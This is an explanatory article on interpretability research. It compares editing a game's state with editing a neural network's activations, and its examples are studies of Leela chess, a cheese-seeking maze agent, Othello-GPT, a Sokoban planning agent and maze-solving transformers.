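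Recording probabilities as well as moves would often prevent this mistake. An edit that lowers the log odds of the sacrifice by 1.0 reduces its probability from 12 percent to below 5 percent. The researchers found an edit that had at least this effect and met their other conditions in 86.3 percent of the puzzles that Leela failed. These edits changed the probability of a move that Leela was not going to play.

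The network may represent the feature even if the probabilities stay the same. Later layers can cancel its influence, or a second route can make up for a change in the first. In the study of longer lines, for example, probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves showed no clear effect on the network's choice of move.

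An unchanged response therefore supports only the conclusion that this output did not noticeably depend on the feature in the positions tested. A researcher can learn more by making the same kind of edit to puzzles that the network solves. If the probabilities change there but not in the failed puzzles, the test can evidently detect the feature, and the failed puzzles must differ in some way. To find out whether the feature is missing from the network or just has no influence on the output, the researcher would have to examine the activations. Even a probe that finds nothing would not prove that the feature is missing, because the network could represent it in a form that the probe can't read.

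## How does editing the state compare with editing activations?

The chess studies used edited positions to decide which of Leela's activations to replace. In other games, researchers have often edited activations without making the corresponding change to the game. This omits a useful comparison, because the state edit shows what the activation edit should do.

### The matching condition

Suppose that some of a network's activations carry the location of the cheese in a maze. If an experimenter sets them to the values they would have with the cheese elsewhere, the agent should behave as it does when the cheese really is there. Let s be the original state, s′ the edited state, and z the activations that supposedly carry the feature. The matching condition is

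π(s, with z set to its value in s′) ≈ π(s′)

where π gives the probabilities of the actions. On the right, the network simply receives the edited state. On the left, it receives the original state, and the experimenter changes only z partway through the calculation.

The condition is informative only when z is a small part of the network, such as the activations for one square, because copying a whole layer makes the two sides equal by definition.

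The match can also be partial. In the corridor example, moving the cheese lowered the probability of "right" from 0.9 to 0.2. If an activation edit lowered it only to 0.6, the log odds would fall by 1.79 instead of 3.58, so the edit would reproduce half the effect.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a related condition mathematically. They call a representation causally complete if its value determines the network's entire output, which they think may be possible for simple artificial tasks. Their weaker version requires the value to determine only one aspect of the output, such as which way the mouse turns at a junction.

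Running both edits gives four possible outcomes:

| State edit has the predicted effect | Activation edit has the same effect | What this supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Behaviour depends on the feature, and these activations carry at least some of it | Whether the activation edit works in an abnormal way |
| Yes | No | Behaviour depends on the feature | Whether the feature is stored elsewhere, or the edit came too late in the calculation |
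| No | Yes | These activations can influence behaviour | Whether something unrelated spoiled the state edit, or the agent normally ignores the feature |
| No | No | Nothing yet suggests that behaviour depends on the feature | Whether both edits were too weak, or another part of the network compensated |

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for an internal representation of the cheese's location in the maze agent that had trained with cheese near the top-right corner. They first examined its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a junction. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

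Three distances predicted whether the agent would do so with 82.4 percent accuracy: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the junction to the cheese in steps, and from the junction to the cheese in a straight line. Leaving out the distance to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9 percent. Leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point, so this is only slight evidence that the agent uses both of them. The comparison is also between different mazes, not edited copies of the same maze.

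They then examined the activations about halfway through the network. These form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. They looked at the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

These channels were tested by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely action at the junction in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure is a useful control because it includes the effect of anything else the channels carry.

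The proper comparison for the 40 percent would be how often the agent's action changes when the real cheese moves to the new location. The figure is not a success rate, because the action at the junction shouldn't change if the new location is on the same branch of the maze as the old one.

A smaller test in 30 mazes gave weaker results. Averaged over every open square, the action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the activations came from mazes with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88 percent when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. With 11 other random channels, they changed by 0.54 and 0.60 percent. So the cheese's location matters more in the chosen channels, but most of the change occurred even when the location stayed the same. Averaging over the whole maze may understate the effect, since the cheese's location should matter most at a few junctions.

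### Steering with a single number

Mini and colleagues also set activations by hand. They raised a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5 at the point corresponding to a target square. The agent often headed for that part of the maze, although they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to the target. For a route of t steps, with probabilities p₁ to pₜ of taking each correct step, the score is

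(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This score is a kind of average probability per step, so long routes don't score badly just because they are long. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. At those per-step probabilities, the agent would have about a 1.3 percent and a 2.6 percent chance, respectively, of making no wrong turn on a ten-step route.

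Some of that probability isn't due to the edit, because the agent already tends to walk towards the top-right corner. The edits raised the score for targets at every distance from the agent's usual route, but targets far from that route remained hard to reach.

A heatmap in the paper shows that placing real cheese on the target worked better than any of the activation edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese. This inference is reasonable because the later layers receive all their input through these 128 channels. If the 11 channels carried all the information about the cheese, setting them to the right values should have the same effect as the cheese itself.

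But part of the gap may come from hand-set values that were too crude. Real cheese probably affects several neighbouring activations, and by different amounts in each channel. Copying all 11 channels from a run with real cheese on the target would capture these differences. Any remaining gap would have to come from the other 117 channels, and copying only those would show how much of the effect they produce by themselves.

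### Why subtracting works and adding does not

Mini and colleagues tried another edit that changes the whole layer. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of activations:

v = A(cheese) − A(no cheese)

They call v the cheese vector. In 100 mazes, subtracting it at the junction made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect on that probability.

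The paper offers no explanation for the asymmetry, but the arithmetic suggests one. With the mouse at its starting square, the two edits give

A(cheese) − v = A(no cheese)

A(cheese) + v = 2A(cheese) − A(no cheese)

At the starting square, subtracting the vector therefore produces exactly the activations of the same maze without cheese, so it must have the same effect as removing the cheese from the game. At other squares the match is only approximate, because the experimenters kept using the vector from the starting square. Subtracting it still often made the agent act as if there were no cheese, though not in every maze.

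Adding the vector doubles the difference that the cheese makes to the activations, and the resulting activations may not occur in any ordinary maze. The later layers may respond to the presence of a cheese signal at a location regardless of its strength. If so, doubling the signal wouldn't make the agent pursue the cheese any more strongly.

Another of their vectors fits this account. They altered a maze so that the agent could reach a point farther into the top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting vector, but not subtracting it, reproduces the activations of a real maze. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, while subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

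These vectors change the whole layer, so their success doesn't show which activations carry the feature. However, a difference measured with the mouse at one square still worked as the mouse moved. The cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze.

### Editing a board that the network never receives

In the maze, an experimenter can always move the real cheese for comparison, but the Othello network, Othello-GPT, receives only moves, so nobody can edit its input to change just one disc. Li and colleagues instead adjusted the network's activations step by step until a probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, then had the network predict the next move.

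They scored the result by counting the legal moves on the edited board, taking the same number of the network's most probable moves, and comparing the two sets. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also takes the place of a correct one.

| Boards after the edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

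An average of 0.12 errors means about one wrong move in every 17 boards. The network's errors without an edit measure how many legal moves the colour change affects, so the predictions must change correctly for the score to be low.

Li and colleagues compared the edited network's predictions with the rules of Othello rather than with the network's response to another list of moves. The choice makes little difference for reachable boards, because the unedited network's top prediction is illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. For unreachable boards, the rules are the only available standard.

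After a single edit in one example, the next layer partly restored the disc's original colour, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. The later layers can still use activations for earlier moves in the list, which the experimenters did not edit. An edit can therefore fail even when it changes the right feature, because other copies of that feature remain.

Li and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe because simpler linear probes had failed to read the colours accurately. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. Linear probes reached only about 75 percent accuracy when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but up to 99.6 percent when they were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine"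 refers to the player about to move.

This made a much simpler edit possible. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, scaled by a chosen factor. The average error was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, with an average error of 0.02. The earlier method's edits had changed behaviour largely as expected before anyone knew the simplest description of the feature, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the description it's based on is the best one.

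They also found signs that the network has a second way to find legal moves. Late in a game, it often reached the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end of a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing a disc in the activations still worked then, with an average error of 0.112 compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use the board even when it can find many of the moves another way.

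### Comparing the edit with a real alternative move

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, came closer to testing the matching condition directly. They chose two possible next moves in an unfinished game. They ran the network on the game with the second move, but edited its activations to represent the board that the first move would have produced. Then they compared its output with its output when the first move was actually played.

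On average over 50 games, the outputs became more alike when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, although probes there could read the board with 99.5 percent accuracy. The network has probably already used the board to choose its moves by then.

A one-layer network gave a similar result. It usually predicted legal moves, and a probe could read the board from its activations, but editing the board's representation in those activations didn't change its predictions in the expected way. A four-layer network behaved much like the eight-layer one. If Hazineh and colleagues had tested only the last layers or only the smallest network, they might have concluded that such networks never use the board.

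In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) built closely matched pairs of games that suit tests like this. The two games in a pair share the same opening moves, then end with different legal moves by the same player. One move flips exactly one disc. The other leaves that disc alone and, in the strictest version, affects no square on any line through it. They collected 1,000 pairs, spread evenly over 25 stages of the game.

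A probe's log odds for who owned the disc differed by 13.98 between the two moves, so the odds differed by a factor of more than a million. The result of editing the list of moves clearly shows up in the network's activations. But this measures the probe's output rather than the network's predictions, and the probe had trained on most of the same games. The boards also differ in where the new disc lies and which other discs it flips. One could use these pairs to test the matching condition by copying only the activations that represent the chosen disc from one run into the other, then checking the predicted moves.

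### When the activation edit works and the state edit fails

In some studies, the network handles a change to its activations but not the same change to its input. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied networks that receive a maze as a text list of open passages, separated by semicolons, and write out the route to a goal. They focused on two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes.

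They trained a sparse autoencoder to find where the networks stored each passage. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one recognisable feature. Each passage corresponded to one number in Terry and two in Stan, where one of the two seemed to mark semicolons in general.

The experimenters added a passage by raising its number to the highest value they had seen, and removed one by setting its number to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network then gave the right route for the changed maze. Adding passages worked more often than removing them. In Stan, 35 percent of additions succeeded and no removals did.

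The removals failed in Stan because it couldn't handle a list longer than those it had trained on. To test a removal, the experimenters first had to give the network a maze with an extra passage in its list, so Stan failed before they removed anything. Adding the passage to the activations avoided this problem because the list stayed the same length.

Someone who had only lengthened the list might have concluded that Stan can't use another passage. A better state edit would replace one passage with another, so that the list stays the same length.

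Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. The edits may also have differed in strength. To add a passage, the experimenters raised its number at every semicolon in the list, whereas a real passage normally has a strong effect only at its own semicolon. When they removed a passage, the text describing it was still in the input, and later layers might have used it.

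### Changing a plan without changing the level

A state edit can't directly change something that exists only inside the agent, such as a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. They trained probes to predict two things about each square from the agent's activations: whether the agent would step onto it and from which direction it would next do so, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction it would next do so. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

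To test whether these readings corresponded to something the agent used, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

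As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the success rates at each of the network's three layers:

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

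The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, so an arbitrary disturbance can sometimes push the agent onto the long route. Without this control, the 56.2 percent for boxes at the first layer would look like stronger evidence than it is. The evidence is strongest at the third layer. The 200 levels in each test came from 25 original designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

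The state edit closest to this activation edit would be to block the short route with a wall. The long route would then be the best one, so the agent should take it, but this would show only that the agent responds to walls. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, the short route stayed open and the agent still took the longer one after its activations were edited, which supports the claim that those activations help determine its route.

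The two edits could still be useful together. If adding a wall and editing activations both send the agent along the long route, researchers could use probes to compare the agent's plans after each edit. Similar plans would suggest that the activation edit redirected the agent's normal planning. If the plan after the activation edit were disconnected or contradictory, the agent might have taken that route by accident.

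### Activations that no input produces

Unlike a state edit, an activation edit can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such combinations with three common editing methods and explained why these combinations can mislead researchers.

Suppose a network uses two activations, and all the pairs it normally produces lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the circle. If an experimenter combines the first activation from (r, 0) with the second from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the circle, 1.41r from the origin, even though each value is normal on its own.

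The same thing can happen when someone copies the activations of 11 channels from one maze into another. The agent trained on mazes with a single piece of cheese, but after the copy, those channels may indicate cheese in one place while the other 117 still carry traces of it somewhere else.

Such departures are harmless if the later layers ignore them. To show how they can do damage, Grant and colleagues constructed a tiny network with four inputs, a to d, and three units:

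u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if any unit is above zero. Its ordinary inputs belong to two classes:

| Class | Inputs (a, b, c, d) | Active unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | u₁ |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | u₂ |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | None |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | None |

An experimenter now wants to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A". But u₁ and u₂ are still zero, and the output comes entirely from u₃, which is never active for any ordinary input. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises A, although it seems to.

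An edit can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. In an extension of the example, the network normally can't give a third answer, C, while a separate context signal is below 1. After the same edit, the network answers C once the signal exceeds 0.75. Tests with a weaker signal would miss this change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far their edits take the activations from normal, and repeat the edits in different contexts.

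The value of +5.5 in the maze network raises this concern. Mini and colleagues tried a range of values and picked the best by hand on one maze. The edit also worked in other mazes, so the hand-picking doesn't account for the result. But they chose the value for its effect on behaviour, and real cheese may not produce it. An experimenter could record how high channel 55 goes with real cheese in many places, then repeat the test within that range. The experimenter could also check whether the neighbouring activations look as they do around real cheese.

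Grant and colleagues developed a training method that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, and in artificial tasks it made the edits work better on new cases. But they point out that this only lowers the risk of switching on unused parts of the network. How much any departure from natural activations matters also depends on the claim. It is a serious objection to a claim about how the agent normally finds the cheese, but not to a claim that a certain edit can steer the agent.

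### Cost, access and the claims each method supports

| | State edit | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A game whose state the researcher can change, and the agent's moves | The network itself, with the ability to change it partway through a calculation |
| Preparation | Checks that the state is legal and a way to find the correct action | A search for the right activations, often with probes or other trained tools |
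| Runs per test | Usually one for each edited state | One for each place in the network, or 960 for each chess puzzle |
| Main risk to specificity | The edit changes other features of the state | The activations carry other features, or copies of the old value remain elsewhere |
| Possible abnormality | A state unlike those in training | Activations that no state produces |
| Claim when it works | Behaviour depends on the feature in these states | Behaviour depends on these activations at this point in the calculation |

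With many commercial language models, outsiders can edit the chess position in the prompt but can't access the model's activations. Even with an open network, editing activations may take much more work than editing the state, because the probes have to be trained first. Bush and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes to train their probes, and Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 Othello games. Once a probe is trained, though, adding its pattern to the activations takes almost no extra work.

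A state edit is usually the better place to start when the game allows one, because it shows whether there is an effect to explain and how large it is. The researcher can then copy activations from the edited run before trying hand-set values, since the network at least produces each copied value naturally. Random edits of the same size, like those in the Sokoban study, show how much of the result any disturbance would cause.

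If the copied activations reproduce only part of the effect, the next step is to copy the rest of the layer instead and leave the original candidates unchanged. Suppose moving the cheese shifts the log odds by 3.6, copying the 11 channels alone shifts them by 2.0, and copying the remaining 117 alone shifts them by 1.6. The two smaller shifts add up to the full effect, so the two parts seem to contribute separately. If each part alone shifted the log odds by 3.0, they would probably carry much of the same information, and removing either one would make the feature look less important than it is.
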